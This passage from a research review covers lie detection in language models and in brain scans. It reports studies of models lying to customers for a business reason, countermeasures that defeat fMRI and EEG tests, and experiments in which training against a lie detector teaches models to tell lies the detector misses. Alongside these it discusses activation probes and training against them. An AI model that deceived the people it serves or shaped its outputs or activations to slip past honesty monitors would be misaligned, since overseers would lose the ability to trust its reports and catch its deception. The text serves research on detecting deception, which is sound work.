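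The prompt lets the model choose which lie to tell but still orders it to mislead, so these are instructed lies, despite Nyoma's claim to have fully removed that objection. The lies also all followed a different prompt from the truthful answers. The method needs a truthful reply to the same question for comparison, which is not available when a model lies unprompted in ordinary use. Nyoma also tried to get false answers without instructing the model to lie, by putting social pressure on a Qwen model, but it gave in on only 1 of 27 questions.

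### Why the results differ

Luikham's AUC of 0.918 is far better than the 0.374 that Natarajan's group obtained when a role pressured Gemma 2 9B to deny something it knew. Both probes were trained using instructions to deceive and tested on lies that nobody ordered. But Luikham's training data had the same format as the test data, with a role, a stated fact and a question, whereas Natarajan's group trained on isolated facts. Luikham also trained on replies that were actually deceptive, while the isolated facts were true even after a dishonest instruction. Luikham's model was much larger too, and Luikham selected the layer and token position by their results on the test cases. The two experiments cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

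This comparison suggests that "trained on instructed lies" is too broad a description of a probe. A probe trained on a fleet operator's false delivery report may detect a factory's false safety report because the two are similar, but be no better at detecting a lie in a long negotiation.

Results also differ on whether steering a model along a deception direction affects lying. Luikham found that it does, and Panfilov and colleagues used steering to lower QwQ's share of deliberate errors to 5% or raise it to 96%. But steering the labelled features had no such effect in DeLeeuw and colleagues' experiments, and Nyoma could not steer Qwen2.5-1.5B into a coherent lie about any of eight facts.

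Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count success. Nyoma at first counted any reply without the correct word as a lie, which gave a perfect score, but the replies were nonsense. When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, the score fell to zero. The judge rated most of Luikham's steered replies as coherent, so this mistake does not explain Luikham's success. Model size may be more important, since Luikham and Panfilov's group used models with 70 and 32 billion parameters and Nyoma's had 1.5 billion. Luikham also changed 14 layers at once.

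### Whether the model knew the truth

Researchers can label a reply an unprompted lie only if they show that the model knew the truth and meant to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses whether the model knew the truth. It introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases on topics such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims.

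Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question, for example whether a customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. The model has the policy and the customer's record but no reason to lie. The main analysis includes only cases that it answers correctly. The same model then plays a company's agent and talks to a simulated customer. In one version, its instructions give it a business reason to deny what the customer is owed, without telling it to deceive. In another, they tell it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A judge model counts a lie only if it can quote the false claim from the conversation.

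The table shows how often seven of the 18 models lied to customers who began with little trust in them.

| Model | With an order to deceive | With only a business reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 53% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro obeyed the order to deceive about equally often, but DeepSeek lied 17 times as often without one. How often a model lies when ordered to is therefore a poor guide to whether it will deceive for its own reasons or its employer's. Besides the order, the instructed prompt included a deceptive role and worked examples. The lies differed in content as well as number, with those told without an order relying less on invented policies, omissions and coercion.

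Researchers could easily collect instructed lies from MiniMax-M2.7 to train a probe, but they would get only two or three unprompted lies from 64 cases to test it on. A probe might look reliable on a model that rarely lies unprompted because there are so few lies to miss.

The neutral question rules out many honest mistakes, but it covers only the entitlement, so an agent that invents a fee or a deadline may be confused rather than lying. The researchers estimate how often this happens from conversations in which the agent has no reason to deceive. They did not train a deception probe, but they examined the internal activity of two models in 16 separate scenarios and found a weaker signal that the customer was entitled when the models were about to deny it. In those scenarios, however, the prompt told the models to deny it.

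Some researchers check a model's knowledge after the suspected lie instead of before it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns that a later question changes the text the model is processing and therefore its internal state. To demonstrate this, he used a guessing game in which two models were told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no hidden choice could differ between runs, but the models' later answers varied widely. When the prompt instead stated the secret number, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

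Asking the model later is therefore unreliable for a choice it may never have made, but works much better for a fact that was already in the text. For facts learned in training, the risk is somewhere in between, because a new question may help the model recall something that played no part in its earlier answer.

### Whether it meant to mislead

A language model can give a false answer even when it assigns a higher probability to the true one, because it usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a log containing seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. Both models usually gave the correct answer, "yes", the higher probability. Sampling could still choose "no" in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases it picked a false answer about a fifth of the time. These false answers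 made up roughly 5% of all answers for Gemma and 1% for Qwen, which matters when researchers want to measure a false alarm rate of 1%. A label based only on the text would call them lies, although the activations before the answer may have favoured the truth.

A model may prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trader, Alpha, whose manager, Amy, asked about an insider tip it had acted on. In one version Amy already knew about the tip, so a denial could not deceive her. In the other she knew only what Alpha reported. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know about it, with no difference in payoff.

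This is evidence that what the listener knows can influence whether a model conceals something, as expected if the model is trying to mislead. But the effect depended strongly on the question's wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively phrased ones. A follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

Shkolnikov then tested where the strategy of deceiving comes from. One prompt gave Alpha the goal of keeping its gains and warned that admitting to the tip would forfeit them. Another also told it to attribute the trade to public analysis and not mention the source. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, and the difference remained large when the models could reason before answering. At least in these two models, then, providing a goal and a motive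 did not have the same effect as also providing a strategy.

The probe experiments differ in how much of the deception the model was given. Luikham's factory prompt supplies a motive but no tactic. In Nyoma's bluffing game, the model is told to mislead and chooses only which falsehood to tell. Panfilov and colleagues removed the tactic from the prompt, but had already taught the model both the tactic and a rationale through fine-tuning. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the evidence shows a deceptive objective that originated in the model, since a strategy absent from the prompt may still come from the training data.

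That conclusion matters more for claims about models' goals than for whether a detector is useful. A customer tricked out of a refund has been deceived whether the agent's strategy came from its prompt, its training or anywhere else.

Smith and colleagues think the proposed workarounds for the shortage of reliably labelled cases are valuable but not enough on their own. The newer studies support this view. KnownLieBench can establish that a model knew about an entitlement, and Shkolnikov's test can show that what a listener knows affects concealment on average, but neither can show that a particular false reply was meant to deceive.

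### A control game for probes

A probe that separates correctly labelled lies from honest answers may still not be detecting deception itself. In the brain-scan study by Lee and colleagues, a classifier trained on freely chosen lies also responded to selfish choices in a control game where nobody could lie. Unprompted lies by models raise the same problem. The agent that denies a refund is also serving the company, disadvantaging the customer and responding to pressure, and a probe could learn to detect any of these instead of deception.

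None of these probe studies included a version of the control game, which keeps the same motives and payoffs but removes the opportunity to lie. Some controlled for other factors. Von Klinski's bracket test controlled for obedience, Al Zami's identical denials controlled for wording, and Nyoma's second GPT-2 model controlled for being wrong. Shkolnikov's comparison of an informed and an uninformed manager has the closest design, because it changes only what the listener knows, but he measured the models' preferences between answers and did not test a deception probe.

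KnownLieBench contains much of what such a test would need. In 48 of its cases the customer is not entitled to the remedy, so a denial is true and still serves the company. It also records separately whether an agent made a false claim and whether it withheld what the customer was owed. An agent that withholds a refund without saying anything false resembles the sender in Lee's control game who recommends the selfish option honestly. Researchers could train a probe on the lies and check whether it also scores these honest but self-serving replies highly. If so, they could try applying Lee's correction to the probe's weights.

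Testing probes on these lies would require a model that has accessible activations and lies often enough without being told to. Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in many of the earlier probe experiments, told about 55 such lies across the benchmark's three levels of customer trust. That is enough for a first test, but the lies come from repeated versions of the same 64 cases, so researchers would have to put all versions of a case in the same set when splitting the data into training and test sets.

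## Experiments in which people try to defeat the scanner

Some volunteers in the earlier brain-scan studies earned money by keeping a secret, but nobody had taught them how to hide it from a scanner, which a real suspect might learn to do. The crudest method is to move the head, which spoils the images, but an examiner would notice. Researchers have therefore tested countermeasures that people can use while appearing to cooperate.

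Countermeasures are older than fMRI. Hsu and colleagues cite a 1996 polygraph experiment in which people made the test less accurate by pressing their toes to the floor or counting backwards by sevens whenever a comparison item appeared. A brain scan might seem harder to fool, since people can't directly control the activity of a particular piece of cortex.

### Finger and toe movements

*Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) was the first published direct test of countermeasures against fMRI lie detection. No Lie MRI and Cephos had been selling scans for about five years by then. The study used a concealed information test in which the key item was the person's date of birth and the comparison items were four other dates.

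The 12 people in the main group all went through three conditions in the same order. In the first, none of the dates had any special meaning for them, as would be the case for an innocent suspect. In the second, the series included their date of birth, which they had to conceal. In the third, they concealed it again while using a countermeasure. They had learned to link three of the four comparison dates to tiny finger or toe movements, and they made the matching movement whenever one of these dates appeared.

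The researchers counted the voxels that responded significantly in parts of the lower outer and inner prefrontal cortex, then used a classifier based on these counts to detect whether someone was hiding a date. The classifier detected all 12 cases of concealed knowledge without the countermeasure and 4 of 12 with it. The countermeasure also removed the robust difference between deceptive and honest responses in the group average.

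Ganis and colleagues report these results as accuracies of 100% and 33%. The second figure is only a hit rate, so it doesn't show that the test did worse than a coin toss. A coin would catch about half of the people with a secret, but it would also flag about half of those with nothing to hide.

With 12 people, the exact 95% confidence intervals for accuracy run from about 74% to 100% without the countermeasure and from about 10% to 65% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain, but there is little doubt that accuracy fell. Eight people were caught without the countermeasure but missed with it, and nobody showed the opposite change. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

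### Making the comparison items stand out

Ganis and colleagues attribute the result to salience. In a concealed information test, the key item produces a stronger response because it is the only one that means anything to the person. Assigning a secret movement to a comparison date makes that date meaningful too, because the person has to watch for it and move when it appears.

Suppose, for example, that the birth date produces a response of 3 and each of the four comparison dates a response of 1. The test subtracts the average comparison response from the response to the birth date, which gives a score of 3 − 1 = 2. If the movements raise the responses to three of the comparison dates to 3, the comparison average becomes (3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and the score falls to 0.5 even though the response to the birth date is still 3.

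If participants also used a movement to raise their response to the fourth comparison date, the birth date would be the only one without a movement, which could make it stand out again. Hsu and colleagues, who include Ganis, give this as the reason for leaving one comparison date alone. They also point out that treating the comparison dates differently could reveal the countermeasure.

If salience is the right explanation, the movements are not essential. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that deliberately recalling a memory whenever certain comparison items appear should work too. This is plausible because the brain regions involved, the lower outer prefrontal cortex and the insula, respond during many kinds of mental activity, as the studies of instructed lies showed. Hsu and colleagues argue that these regions are therefore easy to manipulate, since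 a person can activate them in many ways unrelated to the secret.

Planning or imagining a finger or toe movement activates the motor cortex, so an examiner who looked there could detect this countermeasure. That would at least show that the suspect was trying to beat the test, though an innocent person who distrusts the scanner might also try to beat it.

The participants had also practised with the items beforehand. A suspect may not know the comparison items in advance, but could learn them in the first few minutes of the test, because fMRI versions usually show fewer than ten items and repeat each one dozens of times.

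A more serious limitation is that Ganis and colleagues used the brain regions that gave the best separation, which probably inflated the 100%. This may also have exaggerated the drop, since a region chosen because a birth date stands out there is likely to show the largest drop when the date no longer stands out. The researchers said that their results applied directly only to the test design they had used.

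### Disguising recognition of a face

In *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015) tested a purely mental countermeasure in a task that resembles eyewitness identification. Twenty-four men memorized photographs of 200 male faces by making up stories about the people in them. A day later, they saw those faces again in the scanner, mixed with 200 new ones. For the first half of the faces, they reported truthfully whether each was old or new.

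In the second half of the experiment, participants tried to hide from a computer which faces they recognised. When they recognised a face, they pressed the button for "new" and concentrated on the photograph's lighting, exposure and lines, trying to keep the memory of the face out of mind. When a face was new, they pressed "old", thought of someone they knew who resembled it and relived memories of that person. They kept this up for the full ten seconds they had for each face. They received these instructions only after finishing the truthful half, while already in the scanner.

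The researchers trained a logistic regression on brain activity from the truthful half and tested it on the other half. They left out the areas that control movement so that the classifier couldn't learn which finger went with "old" and then fail just because participants had swapped the buttons.

The classifier reliably distinguished recognised faces from new ones when the men answered truthfully. Its mean accuracy fell to chance when they used the countermeasure, according to *Evidence of memory from brain data*. Uncapher and colleagues report that the classification of individual faces was compromised and sometimes reversed, so that the classifier labelled recognised faces as new and new ones as recognised.

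An examiner who knew that the classifier's answers were reversed could flip them back. But the classifier's output would not show the reversal, and an examiner who flipped the answers by default would be wrong about everyone who cooperated. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the mental strategy, because participants always gave the opposite answer as well, which may influence brain activity outside the movement areas.

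In an earlier experiment on faces, a classifier averaged 83% accuracy when people were trying to recognise the faces, but did little better than chance when they were doing something else. So people might beat such a test simply by not paying attention. Uncapher and colleagues ruled out inattention as the explanation for their own result by making the men first decide whether they had seen each face before, and only then choose a strategy. The group maps showed that the men had changed their brain responses even in the hippocampus and the angular gyrus, which are involved in retrieving memories.

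Concealing recognition helps a guilty suspect, and a dishonest witness who had never seen the accused could use the other half of the instructions to fake recognition. The finger and toe movements would not help such a witness, because they only hide a response.

### A mental countermeasure against the concealed information test

A face-recognition test shows hundreds of faces once each, whereas a concealed information test repeats a few items, so a countermeasure that works on one may not work on the other. Hsu and colleagues adapted Uncapher's strategy to their experiment, in which 20 people hid a single-digit number. Whenever the secret digit appeared, participants focused on its font, colour and size rather than its meaning. For each of the four comparison digits, they recalled memories they associated with it.

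Participants needed both parts because using a special strategy only for the secret digit, or only for all the other digits, could have made the secret digit more conspicuous. Ganis's group left one date alone for the same reason. The training was short, consisting of instructions and 12 practice trials in the scanner.

The countermeasure reduced the difference between the secret digit and the comparison digits by more than half. The average response across seven regions, in arbitrary units, fell from 3.22 to 2.06 for the secret digit and rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for the comparison digits, though the rise was not statistically significant. Most of the effect therefore came from making the secret digit less salient, whereas the finger and toe movements were meant to make the comparison dates more salient. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the comparison digits changed less because salience depends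 partly on rarity, so it is hard to make two thirds of the items stand out at once.

To imitate an examiner's situation, the researchers trained a classifier on people who had used no countermeasure, some with a secret digit and some without. They then tested it on people left out of the training. The table shows the results when those people hid the digit with and without the countermeasure. Hit rates are given at a false alarm rate of 20%.

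| Signals used by the classifier | AUC without | AUC with | Hit rate without | Hit rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of seven regions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 80% | 61% |
| 1,069 voxels in those regions | 0.84 | 0.68 | 75% | 37% |
| 26,452 voxels across the brain | 0.79 | 0.73 | 65% | 42% |

The AUC fell significantly for the first two classifiers but not for the third. Hsu and colleagues infer that whole-brain analysis may resist countermeasures better, perhaps because it includes regions that are harder to manipulate.

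The evidence for this is thin. The experiment had only 20 people, so it could easily have missed a real drop, and the whole-brain classifier's hit rate did fall by about a third. The classifier also performed worse than the seven regional averages before the countermeasure was used. Under the countermeasure, it had almost the same AUC as they did and caught fewer people, so an examiner would have gained little by switching to whole-brain analysis.

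Whole-brain analysis looked better when the researchers trained new classifiers on people using the countermeasure. With voxels from the seven regions, the AUC was 0.63, not significantly better than chance. With the whole brain, it was 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.80 for people who used no countermeasure. Adding up to 200 randomly placed spheres to the seven regions gradually raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.79, so the useful information must have been spread widely through the brain.

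These signals may come from the countermeasure rather than the secret. Participants did one thing when they saw the secret digit and another when they saw the other digits, but they treated all the digits alike when they had nothing to hide. A classifier that detects this difference could still be useful, because an innocent person does not know which digit to treat differently. But an examiner would need to train it on scans of people using the same countermeasure or a very similar one.

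Participants in both Hsu's and Ganis's experiments used the countermeasure last, so boredom or practice, rather than the countermeasure itself, might have weakened the response. Hsu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each condition and found no sign that the response faded. This makes boredom an unlikely explanation, though an experiment that varies the order is still needed.

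### Slow responses as a warning sign

A mental countermeasure involves no movement, so activity in the motor cortex does not reveal it. It takes effort, though, which might slow people down. In Hsu's experiment, the average response time was 554 milliseconds with the countermeasure and 538 without it. The difference was not significant, and it is far too small to show that someone is using a countermeasure if the examiner doesn't know that person's normal speed.

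Response times have been more useful in tests based on electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG versions of the concealed information test usually measure the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 to 800 milliseconds after something rare and meaningful appears. Covert movements can weaken this test too. In the older versions, the participant has to recognise items while watching for a target that requires a different button. Dividing attention between these tasks reduces the P300 to the key item, and a countermeasure divides attention further.

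Peter Rosenfeld, who also worked on the finger-and-toe study, designed the Complex Trial Protocol with colleagues to reduce this problem. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test*, explain that it separates the two tasks. When an item appears, the participant presses a button that means only "I saw it", and decides afterwards whether the item is the target. The participant can therefore give full attention to recognizing the item, and the key item produces a larger P300.

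The protocol also made countermeasures easier to notice. People took longer to press the "I saw it" button when they first carried out a secret action, such as silently saying their own name. But people can learn to do both at once, which removes the delay. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that the P300 still identified more than 80% of people trained in this way, compared with over 90% in tests without countermeasures.

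People may also be able to suppress the memory itself. Two papers cited in the review, from 2013 and 2015, found that people could voluntarily reduce their P300 response to memories of events, though this may not work for facts as familiar as one's own name. The review concludes that countermeasures seem to have a modest effect on a well-designed Complex Trial Protocol, and that perhaps only highly trained people can use them. The protocol has so far resisted countermeasures much better than fMRI has, although Rosenfeld's group had to revise its methods as people learned new ones.

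### Names that pass too quickly

Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, tried to leave people no time to use a countermeasure. They showed first names on a screen in streams of 15, at ten per second. At that speed people do not consciously notice most of the names, but their own name tends to catch their attention involuntarily, and when it does, it produces a P300.

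The participants pretended to have a different name and denied seeing their real one. Each stream contained one important name, which was the person's real name, the assumed name or one of two comparison names. The comparison names appeared as often as the real name over the whole test.

Three groups of ten people each tried a different countermeasure. One group concentrated on not seeing their real name. Another counted how often the comparison names appeared, and the third tried to spot one of those names and treat it as their own. Bowman and colleagues report that the test still worked against all three.

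The explanation is that people cannot stop themselves from noticing their own name, and cannot make a comparison name important if they don't notice it. But the groups were small. Even if the test had caught everyone in a group of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would extend down to about 69%. A person's own name is also an unusually strong stimulus, whereas a burglar who stole a gold watch may not notice the words "gold watch" in a rapid stream.

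### Reactions to feedback

Zheng and colleagues measured a response that their countermeasure did not target. They randomly assigned 90 people to three groups of 30. Two groups stole a ring from an envelope, and the third walked around the same room without stealing anything. Everyone then took a test in which the ring was the key item and four other pieces of jewellery were comparison items. One group of thieves used a countermeasure, silently thinking of their first name when one comparison item appeared and their last name when another did.

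After each answer, the screen showed "+4" if the answer had supposedly tested as true and "−2" if it had supposedly tested as a lie, but the feedback for the ring and the comparison items was random. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that someone with something to hide would care more about the feedback on the ring, regardless of how much the ring itself stood out.

The countermeasure worked on the ordinary P300. The response to the ring exceeded the response to the other jewellery by 6.1 microvolts in thieves who didn't use the countermeasure, 2.7 in thieves who did, and 0.2 in innocent people. But the P300 to the feedback still separated the thieves who used the countermeasure from the innocent group with an AUC of 0.86, and Zheng and colleagues found no loss of accuracy compared with thieves who didn't use it.

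This shows that a countermeasure aimed at one response can leave another intact. The experiment did not test how hard it is to control the reaction to feedback, because nobody taught the thieves to try. They could have thought of their names when the verdicts on some comparison items appeared. The method also depends on deceiving suspects, who might stop caring about the feedback if they knew it was random.

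### Why fast tests suit EEG better than fMRI

Cui and colleagues used feedback with fMRI in their staged-murder experiment. Rapid presentation is harder to use with fMRI. EEG measures voltages thousandths of a second apart, so researchers can examine the first second after a name appears and ignore everything later. Hsu's and Uncapher's scanners took one image every two seconds, so all 15 names in one of Bowman's 1.5-second streams would pass before the scanner finished a single image.

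The blood-oxygen signal is slow, so fMRI experiments space out their items, which gives people time to use a countermeasure. Uncapher's participants had ten seconds for each face.

Researchers could still show each stream of names in the scanner, follow it with a pause and compare streams that contain the key name with streams that don't, without having to separate the responses to the 15 names. But whatever a person did during the pause would affect the same fMRI signal. If someone noticed her name and then did mental arithmetic for five seconds, her brain's response to the arithmetic would overlap with its response to the name. The arithmetic would not change the early EEG response, which would already be over.

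EEG mostly picks up activity near the surface of the brain and usually needs several hundred presentations of the test items, while a trained fMRI classifier can work from a single presentation of a face. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless suggest adapting the EEG designs that resist countermeasures to fMRI.

### Tests that compare lies with truths

The three fMRI experiments concern recognition. Ganis's and Hsu's participants did lie about the key item, but the tests compared it with meaningless items. In the second half of Uncapher's experiment, participants tried to give a false answer about every face, so there were no truths to compare with lies. None of these experiments shows how well a countermeasure would work against a test such as Kozel's ring-or-watch task, in which both objects matter and the classifier has to identify which denial is false.

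There are good reasons to expect it to work. These tests rely on many of the same brain regions and also subtract one response from another. A volunteer who had taken the ring could do mental arithmetic each time he truthfully denied taking the watch, which might raise the signal for the true answer to the level of the lie. He would not need to learn the comparison items in advance, because he knows which of his answers are true. The pauses of 8 to 12 seconds between questions in *Sex, Lies and fMRI* would have left plenty of time for the arithmetic.

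Something like this may have happened by accident in Langleben's two-card study. Half of the students said they had concentrated on the truth card, and a large area of the brain responded more strongly to it than to the lie card. This is only weak evidence, because the students weren't trying to beat the test and the difference in button presses could also explain the stronger response.

Rehearsing a lie could also make it harder to detect. Memorized lies can produce a weaker signal than unpractised ones, so a suspect who had told the same story for months might weaken the signal without intending to.

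A classifier that used a finer pattern across the whole brain might resist some of these countermeasures. Researchers could check by training it on cooperative people and testing it on others who use a countermeasure while answering truthfully, as Hsu's group did for recognition. Obfuscating a model's activations tests a deception probe in a similar way.

Such an experiment would still use relaxed volunteers. Anthony Wagner, who worked on the face study, said in a Medical Xpress article (2015) that no one knows how a classifier trained on calm people would perform on someone under stress. Stress might make a countermeasure harder to carry out, since a frightened suspect would have to control his attention for the whole scan.

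## Whether models could hide deception from a probe

The volunteers in Ganis's and Hsu's experiments tried to beat the scanner with movements or thoughts the researchers had taught them. A language model might also hide deception deliberately if it knew a probe was reading its activations, had a reason to mislead the probe and could control those activations.

Training could also lead a model to hide deception from a probe without the model planning it. If developers reward replies more when a probe scores them as honest, training strengthens whatever produced that score, which may be honesty or a lie that the probe missed. Experiments have shown that models can evade some activation monitors.

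None of the human studies closely resembles this kind of training. Researchers gave volunteers a strategy and at most some practice, but they did not alter anyone's brain after each answer based on the classifier's output. A suspect who rehearses his story also gets no feedback on which version a scanner would miss. The main experiment on models described below ran for 150,000 training episodes. At ten seconds per answer, the pace of Uncapher's face experiment, a volunteer would need more than 400 hours in the scanner to give that many answers.

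### Telling a model to hide its lie

In one version of the bluffing game, Nyoma tested deliberate concealment by also prompting the models to make the lie sound natural and confident so that the user would never suspect it. Nyoma found that these lies were as easy to detect as those told without the extra instruction. For both models, every concealed lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question.

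The average residual rank was even higher for concealed lies than for ordinary ones. Nyoma cautions against concluding that hiding a lie makes it easier to detect, because the extra instruction lengthened the prompt and residual rank can rise with length. Nyoma claims only that concealment did not help the models escape detection.

Prompt length complicates that claim too, because a longer prompt could have masked a drop in residual rank caused by the concealment. In Nyoma's length-matched role-play test, on a smaller model, padding the honest prompts raised their residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies. Length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap in that test, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

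A larger limitation is that the models were told to fool the user, not the detector, much as a volunteer in a brain scanner might be told to keep a straight face. The countermeasure was also instructed, and the models tried it without practice and with nothing at stake beyond a game. People needed training before they could beat the better EEG tests, so one untrained attempt is weak evidence about a model that has practised or has a motive to hide. Nyoma leaves open whether a model trained to lower its residual rank could evade the method.

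OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* provides some related evidence about the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. If models have trouble controlling even this text, they may also find it hard to control their activations at will, but that is a guess, because controlling activations is a different task.

### Rewarding the lies that a detector misses

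In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a lie detector influences training. Developers often train chat models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. A judge who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth, so this training can reward deception. Cundy and Gleave imagined giving cheap, easily fooled judges a lie detector and sending every flagged reply to an expensive judge who can recognise lies.

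They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply denies it. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the background facts, so the labels don't depend on guessing what the model believes.

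The detector was a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples. It had an AUC of 0.993. For the remaining examples, Cundy and Gleave simulated the judges with a formula that gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1 point. The chance that a judge prefers the lie is

e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

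This gives 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie it gives 12%, although the paper states 5%.

They then trained models on these preferences with two algorithms. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the ready-made pairs of replies. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and a separate reward model trained on the judges' preferences scores them. GRPO therefore lets the model explore different replies and learn which ones score well. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

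| Algorithm | Detector's hit rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies, so training with a detector could make a model more honest. But when the detector's hit rate was below about 70%, models trained with GRPO usually lied in more than 85% of their replies, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of their replies at realistic hit rates.

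A model that lied indiscriminately would not have gained from lying. If the detector's hit rate is *p*, such a model's lies would score 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* points on average, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever *p* is above one third. At a hit rate of 57%, the average would be only 0.29 points. The GRPO models scored higher by lying because they learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed.

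Developers can also limit how far training moves a model. GRPO subtracts a penalty, β × KL, from the reward, where KL measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference model, which in this case rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of the replies were undetected lies, and at very low values they all followed the same template. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

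Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, a strong penalty for departing from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The recommended detection rate is hard to reach. Their own detector reached it with a 1% false alarm rate, on data similar to its training data, but Zhang's probe for falsified reports fell far short of it even with a 2% false alarm rate.

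Flagging more replies does not always reduce lying. In one variant, Cundy and Gleave penalized every flagged reply without checking whether it was a lie. In preliminary runs, lying increased again when the hit rate rose above 90%, a level at which false alarms are common. They suggest that penalizing truthful replies gave the model information about what the detector responds to.

The detector read the activations of the original Llama model as it processed each reply, so the trained models could evade it only through their choice of words. The experiment therefore does not show a model changing its activations to hide a lie. In the 57% case, many lies scored below the threshold but still well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. The researchers also simulated the judges, used only one dataset, and trained models of no more than 8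 billion parameters. Larger models have clearer signals of deception, but they might also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

### Training directly on activations

Ordinary further training does not seem to stop probes from working. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC never fell by more than 0.015. That training was not influenced by any detector, so it did not reward the models for misleading one.

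Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to train a small Gemma model to prefer the replies that a probe scored as least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUC afterwards was still 0.977. New probes trained after the fine-tuning reached an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.770 after similar fine-tuning with a detector that read only the text. They suggest that the model had to keep the distinction between toxic and harmless replies in its activations to learn from the probe's scores. They ran each version only once and call the results noisy.

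DPO uses a probe only to choose between replies. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen instead adjusted the model's weights to lower the probe's score directly, as they report in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). For each token, the penalty was

max(0, 1 + score)

so a score of 0.5 cost 1.5, and a score of −1 or less cost nothing. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

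The researchers first trained models that readily answered harmful questions. With a fixed probe, the penalty based on its reading fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful. When they kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer, although the models seldom refused outright and often produced garbled text.

In the honesty experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B against continually refitted probes, using a dataset of instructed lies, and tested it on prompts that pressure a model to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several per layer, and its replies stayed coherent. Training on instructed lies improved honesty in a different setting, though some of the test prompts come close to instructing the model to lie, as when a user demands an article proving that *T. rex* never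 existed.

New linear probes trained on the finished models had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as before. The researchers tested these probes on more examples of the same instructed lies, so the result shows that the models still represented that kind of dishonesty. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the lies the models still told under pressure.

The same paper discusses earlier attempts to train models with detectors, including *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who included probe scores in the reward to reduce deception. It concludes from this work and Cundy and Gleave's that training with a detector can produce evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and the strength of regularization penalties such as β × KL.

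### Whether to train against a detector

The best-known objection to training a model against a lie detector comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called such training "the most forbidden technique". He would train only on a model's output, not on what researchers find by examining how the model produced it, because people rely on that examination to find out that something has gone wrong. If a developer trains against a lie detector and the detector stops reporting lies, the model may have become honest or the detector may have stopped working, and the detector's results cannot show which.

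The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the danger of training a model against a detector to natural selection. The detector removes the bad behaviour it can catch, further training creates new bad behaviour, and after many rounds only the kinds that escape detection are left. The post would allow such training if the company evaluated an earlier version that had not gone through it and made that version equally available. The detector would still work on the earlier version, but finding no deception there would not prove that the new version is honest.

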